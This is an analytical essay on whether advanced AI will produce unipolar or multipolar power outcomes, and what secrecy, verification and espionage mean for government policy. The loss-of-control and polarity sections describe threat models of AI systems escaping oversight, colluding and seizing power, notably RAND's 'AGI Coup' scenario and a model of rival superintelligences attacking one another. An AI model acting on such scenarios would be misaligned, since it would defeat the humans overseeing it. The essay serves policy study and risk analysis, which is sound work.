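# Unipolar and multipolar AI futures: what each would require of government policy, and whether one government can prepare for both

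## Unipolar and multipolar outcomes, and the policies attached to them

Advanced AI may change the distribution of power in the world, and writers commonly classify the possible outcomes by how many leading powers remain. In a unipolar outcome, one actor, which could be a state, a coalition, a company or an AI system, has lasting power over all others. In a multipolar outcome, two or more actors hold advanced AI and none can dictate to the rest. Governments have to choose policies well before anyone knows which outcome will occur, so the advice they receive tends to start from a guess. Advisers who expect one winner usually recommend secrecy and military strength, while those who expect several powers to coexist usually recommend inspection, openness and treaties.

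Both words come from the study of international relations, where "unipolar" has a weaker meaning than in the AI debate. Scholars in that field often call the 1990s unipolar because the United States had no rival of comparable strength, although it could not simply give orders to Russia or China. They also tend to reserve "multipolar" for three or more great powers, whereas in the AI debate a balance between two also counts. Matolcsi (2026), in *pause at least after unipolarity*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, uses unipolarity in the stronger sense of "something like a world-wide monopoly on violence". A reader objected that the United States already had its unipolar moment in 2000. Matolcsi answered that even then the United States would have struggled to stop a Chinese AI programme by force, since China had nuclear weapons and Russia might have intervened with its own.

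Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as very competent humans. Superintelligence would far exceed human performance across nearly all of them, though Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) still describe it as a theoretical possibility in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers need to train and run AI. Model weights are the trained numbers that make up an AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. A decisive strategic advantage, which some authors call a "decisive military advantage", is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear powers. Whether AI could ever give anyone such a lead is disputed.

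### What to count

People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether an AI future is unipolar, because they may be counting states, superintelligent systems or AI projects. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, published by the London think tank Chatham House, Bego (2026) counts states. Bego puts the United States and China firmly in the lead today but thinks the race may become multipolar as more countries develop competitive AI industries. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft on what they call the polarity problem, count superintelligent systems, so an outcome is unipolar if a single superintelligence shapes the future, whoever built it. One can also count AI projects, meaning the companies or state programmes that train the models. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) cite the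 researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the actual race to AGI is mainly between companies headquartered in the United States.

The number of states, the number of projects and the number of actors able to dictate to the rest can easily differ. If three American companies each trained a superintelligent model and nobody else in the world did, there would be three projects in one state. If the US government could compel the companies, the outcome would be unipolar, with the United States as the winner. If it could not, three private actors would hold the power, and their government would be just another party that had to deal with them. Similarly, if forty states signed a treaty that put all advanced AI work under one agency able to enforce its rules on any member, there would be forty states but only one actor able to dictate to the rest.

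It can also matter how many AI systems there are, not just how many states. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the American AI tricks China into a false deal. In Matolcsi's retelling, the Chinese AI then betrays its own government and installs a pro-American one without bloodshed. Anyone counting only states would have seen two balanced powers until the day of the coup. The useful test for policy is probably who could refuse an order and get away with it.

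### The singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton", the most general description of a one-actor world. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

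A world dictatorship would be a singleton, and so would a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful and friendly machine. Bostrom's most unusual example has no ruler, only a moral code that requires its followers to give preferential treatment to other followers. Once enough people follow the code and can identify those who don't, everyone else benefits from joining, and the code may spread until it coordinates the whole world. A singleton could also contain an enormous variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

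A singleton need not arise through conquest. Bostrom thinks support for one could build gradually if people came to see that only a singleton could solve certain problems, such as arms races, and he cites the League of Nations and the United Nations as limited attempts that followed two world wars. He also warns that one nation's attempt to create a singleton by force could be costly and dangerous if its opponents have significant powers.

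Matolcsi sketches an AI version of the peaceful route. A coalition of major powers develops AI jointly and guarantees every other country's sovereignty in return for surveillance and disarmament. Nuclear states might get a somewhat larger share of resources for giving up their arsenals. The coalition then hands enforcement to AI systems that all members trust. This outcome is strictly unipolar, but governments would reach it by consent and with extensive verification. The offer still carries an implied threat, since Matolcsi wonders whether bee-sized drones could fly into a nuclear power that declines and cut the wires of its weapons.

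Bostrom's main worry about singletons is that a bad one would have no competitors. It would face none of the pressures that can check a badly governed state today, such as emigration, intervention by other states, or the loss of its position to a better-run neighbour. He still judges it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. That could take a very long time, and a forecast with no date is of little use to a government deciding on chip exports this year.

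### The argument and the two packages

The usual case for matching policy to the expected end state goes roughly like this:

1. If one actor will end up dominant, a government should make sure that it is that actor.
2. A government becomes that actor by hiding its AI work and outmatching its rivals. So it should choose secrecy and military hawkishness.
3. If several actors will remain, a government should make coexistence safe.
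4. Coexistence is safe when each side can check what the others are doing and has some reason to believe them. So it should choose verification, transparency and trust between nations.

The first half has had official backing in Washington. As Rendall and colleagues recount, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024, and in September 2026 President Trump was still proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" For the second half, Drexler's *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* proposes mutual verification that would give each side confidence in the limits on the other's weapons without exposing sensitive details.

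Military hawkishness here means seeking security through superiority, denial of technology to rivals and the threat of force, instead of through mutual limits. Verification means checking, by means that do not rely on a rival's word, that it keeps an agreed rule. Transparency is broader: a government lets others see its AI work, whether or not any rule is at stake. Item by item, the competitive and cooperative packages look like this:

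| Item | Competitive package | Cooperative package |
|---|---|---|
| Expected end state | One winner | Several powers with advanced AI |
| Own AI work | Hide progress and methods | Show rivals enough to judge what is under way |
| Compute | Build more, and deny chips to rivals | Let inspectors account for chips and data centres |
| Armed forces | Seek superiority and threaten force | Accept limits that bind both sides |
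| A rival's promises | Assume that it will break them | Check them |
| Chief fear | Coming second | A race, or secret cheating on an agreement |

Real proposals don't fit neatly into the columns. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) assumes that a US government project would aim to reach AGI before its adversaries, and endorses keeping autocracies from global dominance. But it also urges the project's leaders to keep the option of abandoning the sprint if they find compelling evidence that they cannot build AGI safely, and to plan for high-stakes diplomacy. On the other side, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), an essay collection from Perry World House, doubts that traditional arms control suits AGI. One alternative it proposes is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications.

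### The main camps

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. Those who hold the dominance doctrine expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to keep control of it and gain a decisive strategic advantage. The clearest example is Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to secure victory and then offer China a deal. Those who hold the extinction doctrine, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, largely agree about the speed and power of the technology but expect humanity to lose control of it, so that no government wins. Those who hold the replacement doctrine, such as the AI scientist Yann LeCun, expect AI to take over much of the work people do now while the system of separate states survives. Many experts hedge between these doctrines, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, appears in the discussion of all three.

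Only the first of these camps fits the usual pairing of forecasts with policies. People who fear extinction often expect something very like a unipolar outcome, with an AI in charge, so they want governments to slow down together. People who hold the replacement doctrine expect many powers to survive, but Amadori and colleagues think they will treat AI as a standard technological race, in which a country should stay competitive for commercial and strategic reasons and has little need for treaties on the scale of those for nuclear weapons. The taxonomy also has no obvious place for someone who expects several actors to have superintelligence and none to be able to win. The political scientist James Fearon comes close to that position. According to Rendall and colleagues, he thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures that protect a nuclear deterrent. Amadori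 and colleagues also have a stake in the matter, since they want urgent international coordination.

### Predicted, wanted and policy-caused outcomes

"The outcome" can mean the one a government predicts, the one it wants, or the one its policy makes more likely. People switch between these meanings without noticing.

Writers quite often predict one outcome and prefer another. Matolcsi thinks military unipolarity is likely within our lifetime, but he finds the prospect alarming and would prefer nations to agree on a pause in AI development. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that conditions favour a single superintelligence, but they judge that several would be safer for humanity. They suppose that each new AGI has a ten per cent chance of sharing human values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a ten per cent chance of a friendly ruler. If a large population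 survives, about a tenth of it will be on humanity's side, and people might still have some influence in a coalition, as small states do now. They concede that humans could become civilian casualties in long wars between AI systems.

Their calculation also depends on the ten per cent chances being independent. If developers all train their systems by similar methods, the systems may share the same flaw. The ten per cent chance would then apply to all of them at once, removing most of the advantage of having many systems.

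Rendall and colleagues argue that an American rush for dominance could provoke the race that Washington wants to win, because China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. But Amadori and colleagues list the Chinese company Alibaba among the firms that openly aim at superintelligence, and they report a Chinese investment of one trillion yuan in AI and robotics. That investment could be ordinary industrial policy, so Rendall and colleagues' judgement about China seems reasonable for now, though it could soon be out of date.

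A made-up case shows how much the three can differ. Country A leads country B in AI. A's analysts believe that if A races, there is a 45 per cent chance that A ends up dominant, a 25 per cent chance that B does, and a 30 per cent chance of a lasting balance. If neither country races, they put the chances at 20, 5 and 75 per cent. A's leaders rate their own dominance at 1, B's dominance at 0 and a balance at 0.8.

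An adviser who goes by the forecast recommends racing, because it gives a 70 per cent chance of a single winner. But that forecast is for the case where A races; if A holds back, the chance is 25 per cent. An adviser who goes by what the leaders want recommends talks, because they would be nearly as happy with a balance. An adviser who compares the effects of the two policies gets 0.45 + 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.69 for racing and 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.80 for restraint, and also recommends holding back. Restraint scores higher whenever the leaders rate a balance above 5/9, or about 0.56. If ten of A's 45 points under racing are cases in which the AI escapes its makers' control (the risk that Rendall and colleagues say policymakers most need to recognise), and the leaders rate those cases at 0, the threshold falls to one third.

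But the third adviser could easily be wrong about B. Suppose B is racing in secret, so that restraint would give A a 10 per cent chance of dominance and B a 40 per cent chance, with a 50 per cent chance of a balance. Restraint is then worth 0.50, against 0.69 for racing, and racing would still be better even if A's leaders valued a balance as highly as victory. The leaders' preferences and the forecast for what happens if A races are the same as before, so the recommendation changes only because B is secretly racing.

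## What would make a lead in AI decisive

The usual case for either package depends on whether a lead in AI can become a decisive strategic advantage. For that to happen, four things would have to be true:

1. The leader's capabilities jump faster than rivals can copy them.
2. The leader turns the jump into military power before rivals react.
3. That power defeats nuclear retaliation.
4. The leader keeps control of the AI that gave it the lead.

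Since all four conditions have to hold, their chances multiply. Suppose an analyst puts them at 60, 50, 20 and 70 per cent, each assuming the earlier ones hold. The chance of a decisive lead is then about 4 per cent. A colleague who disagrees only about nuclear weapons, and puts the third condition at 90 per cent, gets 19 per cent. These numbers are made up, but people who agree about the pace of AI can easily differ this much.

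### Whether rivals can catch up

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) describe two extreme cases in *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI that draws on interviews with national security leaders. In the first case, AI improves gradually as developers spend more, so a country slightly behind has slightly worse AI. In the second, capabilities improve abruptly at certain thresholds, and a country slightly behind may have nothing comparable for a while. They also point out that models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing at the same time. If that continues, whoever crosses one threshold first will probably cross many others first.

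However, although only a few countries produce frontier models (the most capable at any time), many groups are not far behind. Better algorithms have also brought fast progress, which should help a country short of chips. Model weights are easy to copy, too. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a set of scenarios from the American research organisation RAND, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) expect models to spread if their owners publish them.

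The measured gap between American and Chinese models is fairly small. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) relies on an estimate by Emberson (2026) that American models are around seven months ahead. Building a frontier data centre can take less time than that. According to Epoch AI figures cited by Finke, the fastest build so far took around four months, although the fastest planned at gigawatt scale will take twelve. A rival would still need the chips to put in it. Today's lead is well short of the one in the RAND scenario where the United States comes to dominate, in which other countries trail by more than a year in creating AGI and by several years in applying it.

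A seven-month lead matters more the faster AI improves. Suppose the length of task that the best AI can complete doubles every four months. In seven months it doubles 7/4 = 1.75 times, so the leader's AI can complete tasks 2^1.75 ≈ 3.4 times as long as the follower's. If doubling takes twelve months, the ratio is 2^(7/12) ≈ 1.5. If the follower's AI can complete ten-hour tasks, the leader's can complete tasks of about 34 hours in the first case and 15 hours in the second.

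Neither ratio shows that the leader would be militarily dominant. The longer tasks might all be software projects that don't help either country find submarines. At a ratio of 3.4, both countries could still lack every capability that would change a war, while at 1.5 one of them could be just past an important threshold. In either case, a follower that keeps up its pace reaches the leader's present level in seven months.

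The lead would grow if the leader's AI sped up the leader's research. If that research ran at double speed for a year while the rival's didn't speed up, the lead would grow from seven months to nineteen. With a four-month doubling time, the ratio would rise from 3.4 to about 27. Anthropic has so far found no sustained twofold acceleration, and a rival whose models are only seven months older would probably get much of the same benefit. The first condition doesn't seem to hold today, but that could change quickly.

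### From capability to military power

Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if, by 2030, AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040, the field would have made as much progress as a century would bring at today's rate. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last one first deployed, undersea sensing would be fifty years ahead of where one would now expect it to be when that submarine retires. At that pace, a seven-month lead would be worth nearly six years of research at today's rate.

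Pruet and colleagues also explain how a modest advantage in computing could produce a sudden military one. Some operations contain traps, which are moves that look attractive unless a planner thinks far enough ahead. If a trap becomes visible only at the twelfth step, a planner who can see thirteen steps ahead can set it for an opponent who sees only ten. Around that threshold, a little more planning ability makes a large difference. It is unclear how often real campaigns contain such traps, or how often the traps would still work in bad weather or with broken equipment.

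The main objection is that armed forces adopt new technology slowly. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect of AI depends mostly on how well armed forces assimilate it, and compared an unprepared military to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. Fearon, in the Perry World House collection, argues that even if an AGI had a brilliant idea for drone swarms, someone would still have to build the factories, and the armed forces would then have to make thousands of small decisions about how to use the drones. He doubts that intelligence alone can overcome the conflicting preferences and private information of the people involved.

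*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reaches a similar conclusion about the United States and China. Building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because the AGI would have to do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. CNAS lists five ways in which AGI could shift the balance: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control, and political effects at home and abroad. Several of these could easily reduce the leading country's power.

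The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe make the most general version of the argument in *Engines of Power* (2023). They study general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, which affect almost every industry. Such technologies transform armed forces broadly but after a delay, and much of the effect comes indirectly, through higher productivity in the rest of the economy. Countries benefit most when their armed forces can draw on a strong industrial base in the technology. Their main case is electricity, where part of the delay arose because factories at first used it simply to replace their central source of mechanical power, as Pruet and colleagues mention.

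On this view, AI would still make some countries much more powerful than others, but this would take decades, and the country that trained the best model first would not necessarily win. A rival would have time to notice and adopt the technology itself. The historical comparison is imperfect, though, because advanced AI might speed up its own adoption by helping to redesign factories, which electricity could not do.

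Cyberattack seems to be the clearest exception to slow diffusion, since an attacker can use new software almost as soon as it exists. Fearon accepts that if only one side mastered cyberattack, it could greatly strengthen that side's conventional operations, at least in the short run. The second condition is therefore plausible for computer networks, but much less plausible for anything that requires new hardware and trained crews.

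### Nuclear retaliation

North Korea has less than half South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. He compares war between great powers before 1945 to wrestling, where the stronger side can throw the weaker one, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war. The weaker side may bid higher because it cares more about what is at stake. Even a huge lead in economic output or conventional weapons would not change this.

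To escape retaliation, the leader would need to destroy the rival's weapons before launch or stop almost all of them afterwards. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores and destroy them at roughly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation against a real opponent. Fearon therefore doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success.

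The defender also has many ways to make the attacker's task harder, most of which don't require AGI. It can disconnect its command systems from outside networks, build decoys, or choose its plans at random. If submarines could be tracked anywhere in the oceans, missile submarines could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of anti-submarine forces. A perfect missile shield would give rivals a reason to smuggle weapons into the leader's cities instead. Russia has responded to American missile defence by developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop. A cyberattack might disable a rival's command system, but probably only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the rival's government.

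Some evidence points the other way. Russia and three NATO countries rely heavily on missile submarines, and Pruet and colleagues describe research that could make these submarines easier to find. Superconductors are extremely sensitive to the magnetic disturbance from a metal hull, and those that worked at higher temperatures would be easier to use at sea. AI is beginning to show promise in the search for such materials, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

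Fearon's countermeasures would also take time, which the rival may not have if the first two conditions hold. He accepts that AGI could weaken current nuclear forces, and that the effort to restore them could lead to a dangerous arms race. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, but he thinks highly effective mind control is fanciful.

Fearon seems right about the United States, Russia and China. The leader would have to be almost certain that no nuclear weapon would get through, and it's hard to see where that certainty could come from. His argument is weaker for a state with a small or badly hidden arsenal, and most states have no nuclear weapons. An AI leader might dictate to most of the world while a handful of countries could still refuse. That would still be a multipolar outcome, although for a country with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear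 ally, it might be much like a unipolar one.

A lead can also matter a great deal without being decisive. Early and skilful use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon thinks AI-enhanced targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Leaders may also act on a mistaken belief that a rival is about to escape nuclear deterrence, a possibility raised in debates about pre-emptive attack.

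### Control of the system

People who expect a national victory pay less attention to the last condition, perhaps because it seems obvious that whoever builds a machine will control it. This assumption has some basis. Armed forces have little use for a weapon they can't control, so developers have strong reasons to solve the control problem. A country with a comfortable lead could also use some of that time for testing.

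In RAND's AGI Coup scenario, a few companies rush AI systems into use, and the systems become too important to switch off before anyone realises they are pursuing their own goals. Pavel and colleagues cite several findings in support. Researchers have observed AI systems learning goals that their designers did not intend. People who supervise automated systems often defer to them, especially when they have to decide fast or can't easily verify the answer. Some developers plan to use AI to oversee more advanced AI, which could let errors accumulate. There is also early evidence that language models can collude.

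None of this shows that an AI takeover is likely, and Pavel and colleagues don't try to explain how one would happen. But it gives a government good reason to doubt that it would keep control of a system able to defeat every other country. Such a system would have to be very capable, which would make it hard to supervise, and the government would have to deploy it before rivals caught up, which would leave little time for testing. Meeting the first three conditions therefore probably makes the fourth harder to meet. Even if the system did obey, it might obey the wrong people, and the government could lose power although its country had won the race. Fearon cites work on coups in which a few executives or officials control an AI workforce loyal only to them.

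### One superintelligence or several

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's work on the polarity problem contains the most explicit model of when a lead produces a single winner. Its contestants are AI systems that pursue their own goals, so their makers have already lost control of them.

Suppose the first system needs a time AT to plan and carry out an attack that would permanently disable the second. The second system arrives later by a lag LT and then needs a time DT to prepare a defence. The first system wins if it strikes before the defence is ready:

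AT < LT + DT

The time a system takes to become powerful does not affect the model's result, because the model assumes it is the same for both systems. The lag helps the attacker, so a defence that takes as long as the attack comes too late. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the example of someone who expects a lag of months, an attack that takes days and a defence that takes about half as long as the attack. On the probabilities they assign to that person, the chance of a single winner is at least 92 per cent.

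One argument for expecting a single winner comes from computer security. When both sides make little effort, the attacker has the advantage because it needs to find only one flaw that the defender has missed. Sudden jumps in capability would also lengthen rivals' lag behind the leader. A system that would gain a lot from winning and lose little from failing will usually attack.

Other considerations make it more likely that several superintelligences would survive. With enough effort, a defender can find and fix most of its flaws. More AI projects mean shorter lags between them, and an attacker has to beat every rival to become the only superintelligence. A system that isn't sure whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself, because a rival may be about to attack.

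The same inequality gives a very different answer for nuclear states than for AI systems fighting over computer networks. If a network attack takes ten days, the defence takes five and the second system lags by seven months, the first system wins easily. But suppose a disarming strike takes five years to prepare and the defender needs two years to hide its weapons better. The attacker then needs 60 months, while the defender needs only 7 + 24 = 31, so both states survive. If Fearon is right that a nuclear state can begin defending itself without AGI, the defender doesn't have to wait seven months to start, and the attacker's head start matters even less.

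Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also assume that the contestants don't bargain and that one round decides the outcome. They define an attack as something that permanently disempowers an undefended opponent, so we can't use their model to determine whether such an attack is possible against a nuclear power.

### What tips RAND's scenarios

Pavel and colleagues interviewed 26 people, mainly AI experts, and developed eight scenarios. They chose the scenarios for the size of their effects and do not present them as forecasts. The first four have several developers of AGI, and the last four have one developer or a small group in the lead.

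| Scenario | Result | What tips it |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies | The United States and its allies pull ahead | Defence keeps pace with attack, and the allies restrict chips together |
| Cold War 2 | The United States and China are roughly equal | AGI is too expensive for most others |
| The Wild Frontier | States lose power to many smaller actors | AGI is cheap and spreads easily |
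| The Corked Bottle | A treaty slows development, but both powers cheat | An early accident frightens governments |
| The New '90s | The United States dominates | AI favours attack, rivals trail by more than a year, and the AI stays under control |
| Authoritarian Advantage | China gains influence and the United States retreats | AGI suits centralised rule |
| The AGI Coup | AI systems take power | Human oversight fails and the systems collude |
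| Mushroom Cloud Computing | Fear of American dominance could lead to war | China expects to fall behind permanently |

Cost matters in much the same way in the OpenAI paper. If important capabilities require far more computing than anyone has yet bought, only the United States and perhaps China will reach them. If they are cheap, small groups may obtain dangerous military capabilities. High costs would therefore reduce the number of contestants, but wouldn't be enough on their own to leave only one.

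Whether a lead is decisive also depends heavily on the balance between attack and defence. In Pavel and colleagues' New '90s scenario, AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, which leads the US government to take direct control of AI development. The scenario describes American dominance but includes no way to neutralise Russian or Chinese nuclear weapons, so even this lead may fall short of a decisive strategic advantage.

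### What a government could observe

CNAS advises the United States to track both the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems against key thresholds. Pruet and colleagues propose two measures of inputs. National Inference Compute would be the rate at which a country can keep producing AI output of a given quality. Compute Mobilization Latency would be the time between a decision to use computing for a national purpose and the capacity becoming available. A country with more chips could still be behind in a crisis if its rival can redirect chips faster.

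For the first condition, the obvious measure is the gap in months. If it grew from seven months to well over a year while the leader's research sped up, a government should take the possibility of a decisive lead more seriously. If it stayed at seven months through several large improvements in AI, that would suggest copying is easier than the theory of abrupt jumps implies. Benchmark scores are weak evidence about the second condition. Military exercises would be better evidence, and the condition would look more likely to hold if units with new AI systems kept beating units without them and the time from design to deployment was falling.

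Repeated success at tracking nuclear-armed submarines in the open ocean would be a serious warning that a lead in AI could become decisive, though less so if the other side was already building decoys and moving its submarines. A government could also look at whether developers can predict and stop bad behaviour by AI systems before release. If they can't, the government should lower its estimate of the chance that any country will end up in charge and raise its estimate of the danger.

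Much of this will be hard to see in another country. Pruet and colleagues warn that a rival could make important discoveries in a small data centre with almost no outward sign, and CNAS says there may be no clear moment at which AGI arrives. So a lack of alarming evidence about a rival should reassure a government only slightly. The government can at least measure how long its own armed forces take to field new weapons. If they need four years to field a drone that an AI designed in a month, the rival's forces probably need years as well.

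## Secrecy: what it protects and what it costs

A seven-month lead won't last if the rival can copy the leader's work. Secrecy is the part of the competitive package meant to prevent this. But a government or company may be hiding any of four different things: its model weights, its research methods, how capable its best system is, or the project's existence.

| Secret | Whom it mainly keeps out | How hard it is to keep | What it does for a lead |
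|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Criminals, terrorists and small states that can't train such a model; a major rival only until it trains its own | Moderately hard: the files sit in few places, but a state can spend heavily to get them | Preserves it for as long as the rival needs to build an equal model, about seven months at present |
| Research methods | Rivals with enough chips to use them | Hard: researchers carry them in their heads and change jobs | Preserves it until the rival makes the same discoveries, which could take weeks or years |
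| Capability of the best system | Rival governments, but also outside testers and legislators | Fairly easy for some months, while only staff use the system | Nothing directly, but delays the rival's reaction |
| Existence of a project | Rival governments, the public and most legislators | Very hard for anything that needs a large data centre | Delays the rival's start, probably not for long |

Losing its methods could harm the leader more over time than losing its weights. Suppose a rival seven months behind steals the leader's best model once and learns nothing from it. The lead falls to zero that day, then grows by a month every month until it is back to seven, because the leader keeps improving while the rival's own research catches up with the stolen model. If the rival instead steals methods that account for three of the seven months, the lead drops to four months and stays there until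 the leader discovers something new. In practice, a thief would also use stolen weights to speed up its research, so the first case understates the harm from losing them.

### Theft and copying in 2025 and 2026

The public record has more about stolen methods and copied behaviour than about stolen weights. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding of taking thousands of pages of Google's AI secrets for the benefit of China. The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*, written before the verdict, describes the material as specifications of Google's AI chips and of the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Ding began uploading files in May 2022, and Google detected unauthorised uploads only in December 2023. While Ding was in China,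 a colleague scanned Ding's badge to make it appear that he was at work.

In a more recent case involving much simpler equipment, OpenAI staff found a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Executives often used the room to discuss research, capabilities and dealings with the government. Prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, who they say communicated with a Saudi royal, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). The charge is unproven. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, called state espionage a reality when asked about such threats, but Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of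 The AI Race* notes that he did not blame a state for this case.

OpenAI says it has no indication that the engineer improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. Outsiders have little besides such statements to judge weight security by. A company that sees no sign of theft may have prevented it or failed to notice it, as Google failed to notice Ding's uploads for over a year. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials who testified to the House Intelligence Committee in July believe American agencies have not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

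A rival can also copy much of what a model does without touching its weights, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation. In an April memo, the White House accused mainly China-based actors of doing this on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA later named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a more detailed joint advisory, which Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises. The agencies believe these firms have extracted billions of tokens (small pieces of text) since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. CyberScoop reports that the agencies consider distillation the core of the firms' development strategy.

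The Chinese embassy called the White House's claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The accusers have an obvious interest, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each reported such attacks before the memo. Anthropic's figures, cited by Lawfare, help explain why distillation is hard to stop. Chinese labs had 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a customer who uses Claude heavily could easily reach.

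It is less clear how good the copies are. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, says they lack the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). But a joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China gives a worrying example from Zhipu, also known as Z.AI. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits, programs that use security flaws, about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Zhipu's model is open-weight, so anyone can download it.

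Both claims could be true, since a model might match Mythos Preview at exploits and be worse at most other things. The two committees' chairmen conclude that the United States can no longer count on a six-month lead in cybersecurity, though a five-month lead is only slightly shorter. Zhipu probably didn't need access to Mythos Preview. The agencies say it distilled GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which were easier to access. If copying those models helped, a company gains only a little time by withholding its best model while it sells the next best.

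### The espionage dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that an American race to superintelligence would fail whether or not the project kept its secrets. The paper assumes, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage and that rival governments understand this. If spies can steal the project's work, rivals keep pace and the United States gains little. The paper considers such theft quite possible, citing a 2024 RAND report on the theft of model weights. If spies fail, rivals expect the United States to gain the decisive advantage and may use force while they still can.

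They consider three reasons rivals might hold off. Rivals might not have grasped what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have no reason to race them. The United States might deceive them about its progress. Or rivals might think they could win, but they would think so only if the race were so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety.

The four kinds of secret can leak separately, so espionage can succeed in part, a possibility the dilemma leaves out. Suppose a rival's spies learn how capable the American system is but can't get its weights or methods. The rival then knows that it is losing and can't catch up by copying. This combination is probably the most dangerous, and it is also likely, because a government can guard a set of files more easily than it can conceal a data centre. If instead the weights and methods leak but the rival remains unsure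 how far ahead the leader was, the rival keeps pace and has less cause for alarm.

Partial leakage might therefore be a stable middle ground. The present situation looks a bit like this, since Chinese firms learn enough from American models to stay within several months of them. But the size of a safe gap can change. If a lead becomes decisive at twelve months, a rival seven months behind has a five-month margin. If AI then speeds up the leader's research until a five-month lead is decisive, the same amount of leakage no longer protects the rival. Neither side could measure the margin well, because the leader doesn't know everything that spies have taken and the rival doesn't know what its spies have missed.

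Leakage reassures the rival only if it keeps the lead too small to be decisive. So it can preserve peace while the leader keeps commercial and some military advantages, but not while the leader is on course for the outright victory that motivated the race.

The second branch seems weaker than the first. A nuclear-armed rival that can't steal the technology could protect itself with Fearon's countermeasures, which would be far less risky than attacking the United States. Katzke and Futerman could reply that superintelligence then gives no decisive advantage and there was no need to race for it. This is a good answer to someone who wants the United States to dominate the world, but it is less convincing against a government that wants secrecy for smaller gains, such as better cyber defences, because those would give a rival little reason to start a war.

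### Deceiving a rival about a visible project

Katzke and Futerman doubt that the United States could mislead China about how close it was to superintelligence, because China could monitor energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers' activity. They are surely right that nobody could hide the existence of a large project for long, since a one-gigawatt data centre needs roughly the output of a nuclear reactor.

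It is harder to see how the chips are being used. Developers can use similar chips to train a new model and to serve customers, so a superintelligence project may not be as easy to distinguish from civilian AI as Katzke and Futerman believe. A rival might count every chip in a building without knowing whether they were training a model or serving customers. It would have to rely on indirect signs, such as a company cutting back its services while demand was still rising, or well-known researchers no longer publishing.

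Indirect signs can reveal a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that work on nuclear fission had vanished from Western journals and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be building a bomb.

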